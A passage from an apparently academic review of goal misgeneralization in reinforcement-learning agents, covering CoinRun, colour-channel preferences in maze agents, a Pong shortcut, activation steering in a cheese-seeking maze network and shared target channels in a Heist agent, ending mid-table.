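A feature can also be present in one layer and absent from a later one. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert when it was uncertain. The agent rarely did so when it met a coin in the middle of a level. Most of its requests came at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin.

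Trinh and colleagues then trained a second policy on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. Given the game image, this policy called the expert on 11.4% of steps with a coin in view and never when there was none. Given only the original agent's second-to-last layer, it called the expert on 6.1% of steps with a coin in view and 13.4% of steps without one, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. A linear probe would have tested this more directly. Coins in these levels were often on ledges, so the second policy could do well by calling the expert there even if the layer did contain information about the coin. Hilton's coin direction was also in a much earlier layer of a different network, so the two findings are compatible.

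### Hilton's objections

Hilton agreed that the CoinRun agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but had several objections to the new analysis of its features. The first was that the comparison mixed two versions of the game. Hilton's network was trained on the original CoinRun, which shows the character's speed in the corner of the screen, while the modified levels came from the Procgen version, which does not, so the test changed more than the coin's position. This matters especially for the coin direction, which also responded to the speed display.

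The modified levels had also supplied the data both for choosing the directions and for measuring their attribution. The old coin direction might still have existed, with too small an effect for the factorisation to detect. Hilton suggested choosing the directions in the original game and then measuring their attribution in the modified one. If the coin direction's attribution had fallen, the direction might respond less to coins in unfamiliar places, or it might respond as before but have less influence on the value estimate. Hilton thought both were probably happening.

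Both teams also interpreted features from the image patches that activate a direction most, which can be misleading. These patches are extreme cases, so coins can dominate them even if the direction gives coins only a small weight. In Hilton's analysis, every example patch for one direction contained a buzzsaw, yet the direction often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw on them. The features that appeared to mix coins and ground may therefore have had less to do with coins than the patches suggested. The original "Coin" label may have been too simple for the same reason. This problem does not affect the behavioural results, the critic test or the permeable wall, because they do not depend on the labels.

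### Variety in training

Hilton's team had found that interpretable features appeared only when the network trained on many different levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules. Consistent with this, the interpretable features were about objects, while earlier and later layers were hard to interpret.

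To test the idea, they trained networks on seven numbers of levels, two for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's eight main features were interpretable. The table shows the average for each pair of networks, and the interpretability figures are also averaged over the two judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
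| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The judgements were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher gave a score of 52.5% and the other gave 8.75%. The judges could also sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. Hilton's team considered the hypothesis far from proven.

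Training on 100,000 different CoinRun levels does not separate the coin from the end of the level if the coin is always at the end. The coin's position has to vary, even if only slightly or in a few levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, their agents missed it far less often at test time. In the 2022 replication, agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

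The 2% figure does not apply to every game. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three similar maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a proxy led to different behaviour. With ordinary training, agents pursued the intended goal only once that share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. They also proved that rare levels may not be enough. If a share α of levels distinguishes the two goals, an agent that follows the proxy loses at most α of the maximum reward. Training that gets within ε of the best possible score can therefore leave the proxy in place whenever α is no larger than ε.

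Their remedy is to train more often on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that follows a proxy does badly on levels where the proxy and the intended goal differ, so it trains on those levels more. The strongest version worked well even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it required the best possible score for every level. With estimates of those scores, the same method did worse than ordinary training in one of the games. The remedy also requires the designer to give the correct reward in the unusual levels.

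### Asking a person which reward was meant

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the goal without any reward information from the new levels. Their method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), looks for multiple reward functions that fit the training data. It belongs to a family of methods that train several models on the same labelled data and push them to disagree on unlabelled data. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers cannot check exactly how it does this.

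The agent first learned from ordinary levels which situations brought reward. It then collected images from the first 50 steps of 50 levels where the coin had been moved, mostly while running right. ACE used these images to produce two candidate rewards, one matching "go to the right" and the other "get the coin". A person could look at a typical high-scoring image for each and choose the intended one. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward, with no real reward from the game.

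| Agent | Coins collected with the coin at random |
|---|---|
| Random choice among three rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the reward | 71.70% |

The first row shows that an agent can collect many coins without seeking them. Armstrong and colleagues think the standard agent's small advantage over the agent in that row may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. The ACE agent also turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right wall. This is good evidence that the ACE agent's goal had changed. It is harder to tell how complete the correction was, because they did not report how an agent trained on the true reward scored in the same test levels.

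ACE produced its candidates without a feature list, but it needed images from the new conditions, where the two goals no longer coincided. The final choice also relied on a person who could quickly see what distinguished the two pictures. That is easy with a coin and a wall, but would be much harder with a goal like the red-channel agent's.

### CoinRun since 2025

The main CoinRun experiments on goals date from 2020 to 2024 and used small networks. Two studies from 2025 used the game for other purposes. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) describes training 3,000 CoinRun agents on 20 levels each to predict from a network's weights how well it will do on 500 new levels. When the coin is in its usual place, this score cannot distinguish an agent that seeks coins from one that runs right. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares what five kinds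 of agent attend to in the image, but each agent trained on only ten levels, and Hilton's team had already found few interpretable features in networks trained on 100 levels.

Recent work on how goals generalise has used simple mazes more, because researchers can train many agents in them and vary one thing at a time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 maze agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours, and trained some of them on two different goals in turn. They then gave the agents choices between pairs of objects, including new ones. For agents trained without distracting objects, they could assign each object a single score and use the scores to predict which object an agent would choose more often. These predictions were right for about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Preferences from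 the first stage of training often survived the second. Brown and Young could also predict much of this behaviour from an agent's training history, in a setting where they had chosen the shapes and colours that distinguished the possible goals.

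## Maze agents that chose a colour channel instead of a shape

In CoinRun, moving the coin shows whether an agent follows the coin or heads for the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze experiment in which position could not show which feature the agent followed. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the only route to the gem ran through the line). They interpreted this as generalising by colour rather than shape. They proposed that the agent's behavioural objective was to reach the yellow object, but acknowledged that other objectives might fit their results.

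Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 maze agents to find the cause of this preference. They concluded that the agents had mostly learned to detect the line through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary.

### Rebuilding the test

The original test was flawed because the software shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which could erase an object in large mazes. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time, so an agent that went to the gem often had no visible alternative. The line and the gem were also slightly different yellows.

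Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore redrew the objects in pure colours, with each channel either fully on or fully off. They fixed the maze at 5 by 5 squares and removed dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training one agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. This let them train 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels, and test each one on the same 1,000 new levels.

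The researchers recorded how often each agent reached a given object first and how many steps it took. A trained agent needs about 4 steps and a random one about 96, so the step count shows whether an agent is still competent. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. To measure how often this happens, the researchers tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent reached the invisible object first about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching an object first 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

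### Why a green line changed the answer

Most of the first 100 agents chose the yellow gem over a red line, as in the original experiment, although several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents chose the line. An agent that seeks either yellow things or lines should have made the same choice both times.

The agents' choices are easier to understand if each colour channel is considered separately. Because yellow is red plus green, a network can find a yellow line using either channel alone. In the green channel, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, while a red line is dark. An agent that relies on the green channel will therefore choose the green line over the yellow gem, but the yellow gem over the red line. An agent that relies on the red channel, like the hypothetical agent in the earlier Bayesian calculation,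 will choose the yellow gem over the green line.

Brightness in one channel cannot be the whole concept, however. The green line and the yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that prefers the line must be responding to something else too, most likely its shape within that channel. On that assumption, four concepts that agree throughout training predict different choices in the tests:

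| Concept | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Red line or green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow object | Gem | Gem | No preference |
| Line of any colour | Red line | Green line | No preference |
| Line in the red channel | Red line | Gem | Red line |
| Line in the green channel | Gem | Green line | Green line |

The original test offered only a red line and a yellow gem, so it could not distinguish an agent that sought yellow from one that used the green channel.

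The maze's background textures are not evenly spread across the colour channels, which may have made green more useful than red. To remove this influence, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. With these agents, the results for red and green lines against the yellow gem looked much more alike. When the agents chose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

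If the channel explains the apparent preference for colour, agents that choose the green line over the red one should also choose the yellow gem over the red line. A regression across the 100 agents showed this relationship, with an agent's choice between the two lines accounting for 56% of the variation in how often agents chose the gem (R² = 0.56). Chance explains little of the rest, because with 1,000 test levels the standard error of each agent's preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. Either the relationship is not linear or the agents differed in other ways. For example, Agent-8894 preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. The researchers suggest that it had learned a preference for the line shape and a weaker one for green.

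Another result fits the channel account less well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the line, and expected no misgeneralisation. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they again split roughly evenly. The yellow line looks the same in the red channel as the line from training, so the agents that chose the gem must have used other information. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain this. They noticed that agents trained on red lines chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80% of the time, as if they were avoiding the other line. They suggested that the agents might perceive green and blue lines as walls. If so, the green in a yellow line might also have led some agents to avoid it, but they did not test this.

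### What the seed decides

The four concepts in the table agree on the training distribution, so an agent earns the same reward whichever one it follows. The concept it learns depends on which is easier for the network to learn and, as these experiments show, on the seed. Someone watching the agents in training could label every one of them "seeks the yellow line" and be correct for every level she saw, but she could not predict from that label that half of them might later choose a green line over a red one.

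To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three colour channels, so the agents had more ways to detect it. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and searched the results for outliers. Two agents did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, so they seemed to ignore the blue channel. Agent-2875 did worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but strongly favoured purple ones. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly competent.

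A search through that many results will always turn up something unusual, but a strong preference over 1,000 levels is not a sampling accident. If one seed in 512 produces such an agent, an investigator who retrains ten times has about a 98% chance of never seeing one, and would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes similar effects in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. In each field, changing something as arbitrary as the random seed left ordinary test scores the same but altered performance on stress tests. The latents that a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its seed, which matters if an investigator wants to state a reward in terms of them.

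In contrast to the original maze result, Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents' preferences more than colour did. But they used only black, red, blue and green objects, so their tests lacked the comparisons with mixed colours, such as yellow, that had shown the original agents choosing a colour channel. They also trained only one agent for each training history, so each agent's preferences might partly reflect its random seed.

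Their data indicate roughly how much a list of colours and shapes leaves out. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how badly different models predicted the agents' choices. Random guessing scored 0.368. The best weighted sum of colour and shape features for each agent scored 0.125, and giving each object its own score reduced this to 0.092. The feature list therefore achieved about 88% of the improvement over random guessing that separate object scores did. Some of the remaining gap may exist only because the object scores involve more fitted numbers, 7,152 against 2,980. The rest would reflect preferences that no weighted sum of the listed features can express.

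### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports that trained agents largely ignored the ball and positioned their paddle by looking at the opponent's. This works because the computer opponent follows the ball. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers, so the paddle may be a more reliable cue.

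They discovered this with a concept-bottleneck policy, which must choose its actions using only a set of named concepts. Their version first lists the game's objects with properties such as position and colour, which in these experiments came from the game's memory. Fixed functions then calculate relations between objects, such as the vertical distance between the two paddles in Pong. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the concepts. In Pong, the tree's decisions depended on that distance.

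Ordinary neural agents trained on images had the same weakness, but a common explanation method did not reveal it. Maps of the pixels that mattered most to these agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, both kinds of agent played no better than random.

Hiding the paddle also produces images unlike any in training, so the agents might have failed because the game looked strange. A different modification makes this less likely. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, kept the opponent visible but held it still whenever the ball was moving towards the agent. On Pong's scale from −21 to 21, the scores of agents trained with the DQN and PPO algorithms fell from 19 and 18 to −15. An agent trained with IMPALA, which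 used a different network, fell only from 9 to 6, so the shortcut is not inevitable. People who had practised the normal game did better in this version, so the agents' lower scores can't be explained by the game being harder.

To correct their agent, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from its list of objects, along with some features they considered irrelevant, and trained it again. It scored 17.5 in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 for the agent with the full list, so it had not needed the shortcut to play well. It could now also play against an invisible opponent.

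A concept bottleneck forces the agent to use the investigator's features, which avoids a mismatch between the two, but the list of features still has to be detailed enough. Delfosse and colleagues included both colour names and separate red, green and blue values. If they had included only the names, a maze agent could not have relied on a single channel, and its decision tree would have revealed nothing about agents that did. The Pong tree was informative about image-trained agents because they happened to learn the same shortcut as the bottleneck agents.

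### Finding a test that separates the concepts

A test can separate two concepts only if they lead to different choices and the agent is still competent enough to act on them. In the simplified maze, eight colours and two shapes make 16 objects, and the 120 possible pairs are few enough to test them all. But experimenters must first choose to vary colour and shape, and none of those pairs would be designed to reveal whether an agent relied on the layout of the walls.

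Blüml and colleagues argue for testing agents on easier versions of their training tasks, where a fall in score suggests a shortcut rather than extra difficulty. Such tests can reveal a problem before anyone has guessed its cause. For example, in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, stopping all the cars reduced one agent's score from 27 to 0. The agent clearly depended on the moving traffic, but the score does not show how.

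A test that exposes a shortcut can also arise by chance. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Neuwirth and Riley, 2021) reported the Pong shortcut about two years before Delfosse and colleagues, who called it previously unknown. Neuwirth and Riley were building an exhibit in which visitors could play against a neural network. Their agents learned to beat an opponent that always followed the ball, but did no better than random against people or against an opponent that moved randomly while the ball was travelling away from it. Neuwirth and Riley suspected that the agents were using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. When they made the ball three times as wide, an agent trained against the less predictable opponent learned to play well enough to compete with people.

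Ramanauskas and Şimşek likewise describe trying green and blue lines before turning to the colour channels for an explanation. They got the idea from the surprising results and could then test it directly by putting a red line against a green one on a black background. An investigator can start by varying many features, but to confirm a particular concept she needs a test that changes it while holding rival concepts fixed, and she cannot design that test until she has thought of the concept.

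Training several models that fit the same data and looking for disagreements reduces the guesswork, as it did for ACE in CoinRun. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method in which the number of such models researchers can train also shows how underdetermined the solution is by the training data. The different responses of the 100 maze agents to the green line were a similar warning, though an accidental one. Researchers saw these differences only because they had put a green line in the maze. Automatic searches for revealing levels, such as the one by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, are likewise limited to the variations their level generator can produce.

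## A maze agent torn between the cheese and the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first tried to predict one of these networks' choices from distances measured in the maze, then searched its activations for features that influenced those choices.

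The network has 3.5 million parameters, 15 convolutional layers and no memory. At each step it receives an image of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. The mouse starts at the bottom left. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares.

Going to the corner was not enough to earn the reward in training, because the cheese could be on any open square in the block. The network therefore had to learn something about the cheese too, unlike the CoinRun agents, which could always reach the coin by running right. Another of Langosco's networks, trained with the cheese always in the corner square, never took a detour to reach cheese.

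### Predicting the choice from distances

If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the mouse's route doesn't show which one it is heading for. Mini and colleagues ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They therefore kept only the mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. They also dropped mazes with the cheese in the training block, which left 5,239 runs. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so a person who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often.

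They tried 11 measures. Ten came from taking five distances, such as the one from the decision square to the cheese, both in a straight line and in steps along the corridors. The eleventh was the distance of the cheese from the bottom-left corner of the grid. They fitted logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of measures x into a probability:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ)])

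Six of the measures, each used alone, beat the 71.4% baseline on mazes held back from the fitting, and the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these six distances was greater. But the measures are strongly correlated, which can make the weights in a combined regression misleading, so Mini and colleagues kept the three whose weights did not change sign over 2,000 random splits of the data.

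| Measures in the regression | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All six useful measures | 84.1% |
| The three stable measures | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner, straight line | 75.9% |
| Without decision square to cheese, steps | 81.9% |
| Without decision square to cheese, straight line | 81.7% |

### Why straight-line distance is a puzzle

Suppose an investigator gives this agent two reward features, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, with weights w_c and w_k. They are n_c and n_k steps away, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. The noisy-choice model then gives roughly

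P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(w_c γ^n_c − w_k γ^n_k)])

In this reward hypothesis space, cheese ten steps away is worth the same whether it is just behind a wall or at the far end of a straight corridor, and no choice of weights can make straight-line distance matter. If the mouse is more attracted to cheese that is close in the image, the space does not contain its reward, even though it includes both the cheese and the corner.

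The evidence for that attraction is weak. Straight-line distance and number of steps from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate. Peli Grietzer, who did the statistical work, reports that dropping the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs. Mini and colleagues also fitted the three measures to 13 networks trained with cheese blocks of different sizes. The other two measures had negative weights in all 13 networks, while the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese had a negative weight in nine, zero in three and a positive weight in one.

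However, the formula also omits the best-supported straight-line measure, the distance from the cheese to the corner, and removing that measure from the regression lowers its accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. Grietzer suggests a reward that might explain this. The mouse would earn more on each step the closer it was to the corner, plus a fixed bonus for cheese, and would ignore the fact that eating the cheese ends the episode. Grietzer doubted that this would fit the data well but had not tested it.

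One result that Grietzer set aside fits the two-feature formula better. In a regression with five measures, which raised accuracy to 84.5%, the mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the corner block was farther from the decision square. Grietzer distrusted this result because this distance had the opposite sign when used alone and seemed to match no intuitive mechanism. But discounting is such a mechanism, since a more distant corner is worth less.

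### The runs that the distances do not predict

Predictions from the three measures are still wrong in 17.6% of mazes. Some of these errors must be due to chance, because the network chooses its moves at random according to its probabilities, and each maze was run only once. Running each maze many times would show what share of the errors is due to chance.

The rest could arise because the true relationship is not a weighted sum, or because the mouse has destinations other than the cheese and the corner. In one maze it settled in a dead end well below the corner, and the regression treats that run only as "no cheese". The mouse's priorities might also change as it moves, which data from decision squares alone cannot show.

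The researchers prefer to think of the network as containing several competing influences, which they call shards, each stronger in situations like those where it once led to reward. When the mouse turned aside for cheese in training, the cheese was nearly always close to both the mouse and the corner, so both kinds of closeness may have strengthened the mouse's attraction to cheese.

The attraction to the corner may have come first. Brown and Young found that when a second training goal shared a feature with the first, their agents valued the shared feature more and the new feature less than they otherwise would have. Similarly, a mouse that had already learned to head for the top right might have learned only a limited attraction to cheese. This is only an analogy, because the cheese network trained on a single task throughout.

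### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. Its activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid over the image, for 32,768 numbers in all. When they moved the cheese, the activity in 11 of the channels moved with it. Channel 55, for example, has positive values where the cheese is and mostly negative ones elsewhere.

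They tested these channels by resampling, which means replacing some of a network's activations with those from a different input. They ran the network on a second maze, recorded the activations of the 11 channels, and substituted them while the network processed the first maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls differ.

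Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the second maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. At decision squares, these channels therefore mainly contribute the position of the cheese, but they also seem to carry something else, since the move sometimes changed even when the cheese was in the same place.

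A broader measure gives a less clear result. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, resampling the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% with the cheese in a random place and by 0.88% with it in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. So the cheese's position matters only for the chosen channels, but more than two-thirds of their average effect remains when the position stays the same. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suspect they picked unusually influential channels, and note that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones.

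### Steering the mouse

If the rest of the network uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, a false value in that channel should send the mouse to the wrong place. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in the channel to +5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese, and the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this, they removed the cheese, made each open square the target in turn, and calculated a normalised path probability. For a direct route of t steps, this is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along it:

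P_path = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1})]^(1/t)

On 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average probability of 0.647 per move, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. The probability of following a whole route is much lower. If every move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete the route without a mistake about 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 about 2.6%. The averages also combine easy and hard targets, since the mouse was harder to steer to squares far from the route between the start and the top-right corner.

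Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits they did not find. However, the edits were crude, and a single artificial value may be less effective than the pattern real cheese produces in the same channels.

They also steered the mouse with whole sets of activations. The cheese vector is the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in a maze, measured with the mouse at its starting square. Subtracting it at every later step made the mouse largely ignore the cheese. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding the vector had almost no effect.

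The top-right vector, which Alex Turner describes in more detail, comes from a similar comparison. The researchers opened a path to a higher square at the top right of a maze, then subtracted the network's activations on the original maze from its activations on the altered one. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner, and adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. But subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner could not explain why.

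### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representations of a goal. One objection is that channel 55 may instead encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. If so, moving the cheese or editing the channel should change that belief but not the agent's desire for cheese.

The researchers replied that a cheese-seeking motivation means the whole part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a target that is normally the cheese, so changing where the network locates the cheese changes part of the motivation. They also argued that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that do not look motivational by themselves. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, so each channel may trigger cheese-seeking under slightly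 different conditions.

Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that finding an active concept in a system does not show whether the system represents something as true or has it as a goal. His simplest example is a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. Raising the reading to 80 would turn off the heating, and so would lowering the setting to 50. A change in behaviour after an edit therefore does not by itself show whether the edit changed the reading or the goal.

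Most of the maze results fit the belief interpretation better. Channel 55 tracks the cheese even in places where the mouse tends to ignore it. When the researchers substituted activations from a maze with the cheese far from the corner, the mouse usually went to the corner, as it often does when real cheese is that far away. If its desire for cheese had been stronger, it should have kept heading for the cheese.

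The cheese vector's asymmetry also makes sense if the vector mainly encodes the presence of cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it removes that information, while adding it provides nothing new. In many mazes, though not all, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first. A vector that encoded a general desire for cheese would not depend on the cheese's position in this way.

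The top-right vector may also encode a location. When Turner took the vector from a very small maze and added it in a large one, the mouse went to the middle of the large maze. The software centres small mazes in the image and surrounds them with walls, so the top-right corner of a small maze is near the middle of a large one. If the vector encoded a desire to reach the top-right corner of the mouse's current maze, the mouse should have gone to that corner of the large maze.

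The best value the researchers found when editing all 11 channels together was only +1.0, compared with an unusually high +5.5 for a single channel. A single edited channel may need a large value because the other ten do not match it. The +5.5 therefore may not support the motivation interpretation, even though a belief about location would not seem to need such a high value.

The differences between channels 42, 55 and 88 are better evidence for the researchers' view, but they come from observing the effects of edits in a few mazes. A network that uses the same location information in several ways could also produce them. The dispute is partly about what to call a motivation, but it also matters for proposals to align an AI by retargeting its internal search. An investigator who can only change where an agent locates its target may not be able to predict what a more capable planner will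 do with that information.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found another sign that the network can respond to cheese without moving the mouse towards it. They mapped which parts of the image most affected the output of a cheese-maze network. In one maze, the area around the cheese stood out even as the mouse moved away from it, towards the top right. They wondered whether the corner might be a stop on the way to the cheese. But when they put the mouse in that corner and the cheese at the bottom left, the mouse had less than a 10% probability of moving left, towards the cheese. These are single examples, but they count against that explanation.

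*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent's beliefs and actions separately. The researchers had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid written out as text. They trained some probes to decode from its activations where it located itself and the goal, and others to decode its planned moves. This let them judge its actions against its own map, even where that map was wrong. The decoded maps were coarse, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with them.

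In one version of the task, the grid contained a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. A probe that located the key would not by itself have revealed this attraction. Arghal and colleagues also had an advantage over anyone studying the maze network, because they had told the model which square to reach and could use that as the candidate goal.

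### From a tracked location to a reward

An investigator who wants to use the network's own features as a reward basis can't simply give channel 55 a positive weight. The channel's activity follows the cheese, which stays in the same place while the mouse moves. Adding up the channel's grid would give roughly the same reward wherever the mouse was, so the mouse would have no reason to approach the cheese.

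She needs a feature that relates the mouse to the cheese. If m_ij is a map of the mouse's position and c_ij a map of the cheese's, one candidate is

r_cheese(s) = w_c Σ_ij m_ij(s) c_ij(s)

This reward is large only when the two maps overlap. Trim and Grayston found channels in an early layer that respond near the mouse, although they peaked slightly below its position. But the reward multiplies two learned features, so no weighted sum of separate channels can express it.

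She also needs a similar term for the corner and a rule for weighting each term. If the regressions are right, the weight on cheese, w_c, depends on how far the cheese is from the corner. The 11 channels supply the location, but not this weight.

To find the weight, she could look for an edit that leaves the represented position of the cheese unchanged but makes the mouse more or less willing to go there. The cheese vector doesn't do this, because subtracting it seems to remove the represented position.

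### Direction channels in the last layer

A later analysis of the same network examined the last convolutional layer for the source of the misgeneralisation. It began with two mazes that differed by a single wall, which determined whether the route to the cheese led up or right. Several channels responded very differently to the two mazes. The route usually led up when total activity in channel 121 was high, and right when activity in channel 73 was high.

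These channels were reliable only when the cheese was in the training block. At decision squares where channel 73 was highly active, the mouse went right in 98% of cases when the cheese was in the block, and right always led to the cheese. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went right in 98% of cases, but right led to the cheese in only 33% of cases and to the corner in 65%. The final layers responded to the channel the same way in both situations, but with the cheese outside the block, the channel was often active for the route to the corner.

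Editing confirmed that such channels affect behaviour. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, setting channel 121 to zero raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. This shows that the channel pushes the mouse upwards. But almost any edit that made the mouse less likely to go up would have helped in those mazes, so the result does not show that the error begins in this channel. The analysis also did not explain why the channel becomes active for the route to the corner.

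An investigator who saw only training mazes could reasonably label channel 73 "the cheese is to the right". In other mazes, "go right" would be a better label, because by this layer the network has already combined the influences of the cheese and the corner into a direction. Channel 55, halfway through the network, still tracks the cheese's location whether or not the mouse will go there. A description of the agent's goal would have to include the computation between these layers that weighs the cheese against the corner, and neither analysis identified it.

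## Agents that juggle several targets without a feature for each

The maze mouse had two destinations, and eleven channels tracked one of them, the cheese. In Heist, another Procgen game, an agent may have to reach four objects in turn. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a player who moves through a maze to steal a gem hidden behind coloured locks. Each lock opens only with the key of its colour, and the collected keys appear in a corner of the screen. The natural set of features has one for each object: blue key, green key, red key and gem.

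For a 2026 master's thesis, a researcher trained a small network with five convolutional layers until it had mastered Heist, then looked inside it for a separate feature for each target. In the training levels, the agent always needed the keys in the order blue, green, red. The network used largely the same channels for all four objects, the three keys and the gem.

### One set of channels for four objects

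The researcher recorded the agent walking to an object in a T-shaped maze. At every step, the network also processed copies of the image with that object replaced by each of the other three. The same channels were active for all four objects, but at different average levels. The correlation over time between the network's activity for different objects averaged 0.956 in a late convolutional layer, conv3a, and 0.931 in the last one, conv4a.

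These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the four images differ in only one object. A channel whose activity didn't depend on the object's identity would also give nearly identical curves. The consistent gap between the curves is more informative, because it means the level of activity depends on which object is there.

To test whether the level affects the agent's choice, the researcher built a maze with four arms, an object in each and no locks. The agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first in 93% of runs. The researcher then added one fixed number, the offset, to every activation in a layer.

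| Layer changed | Offset | Object the agent chose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
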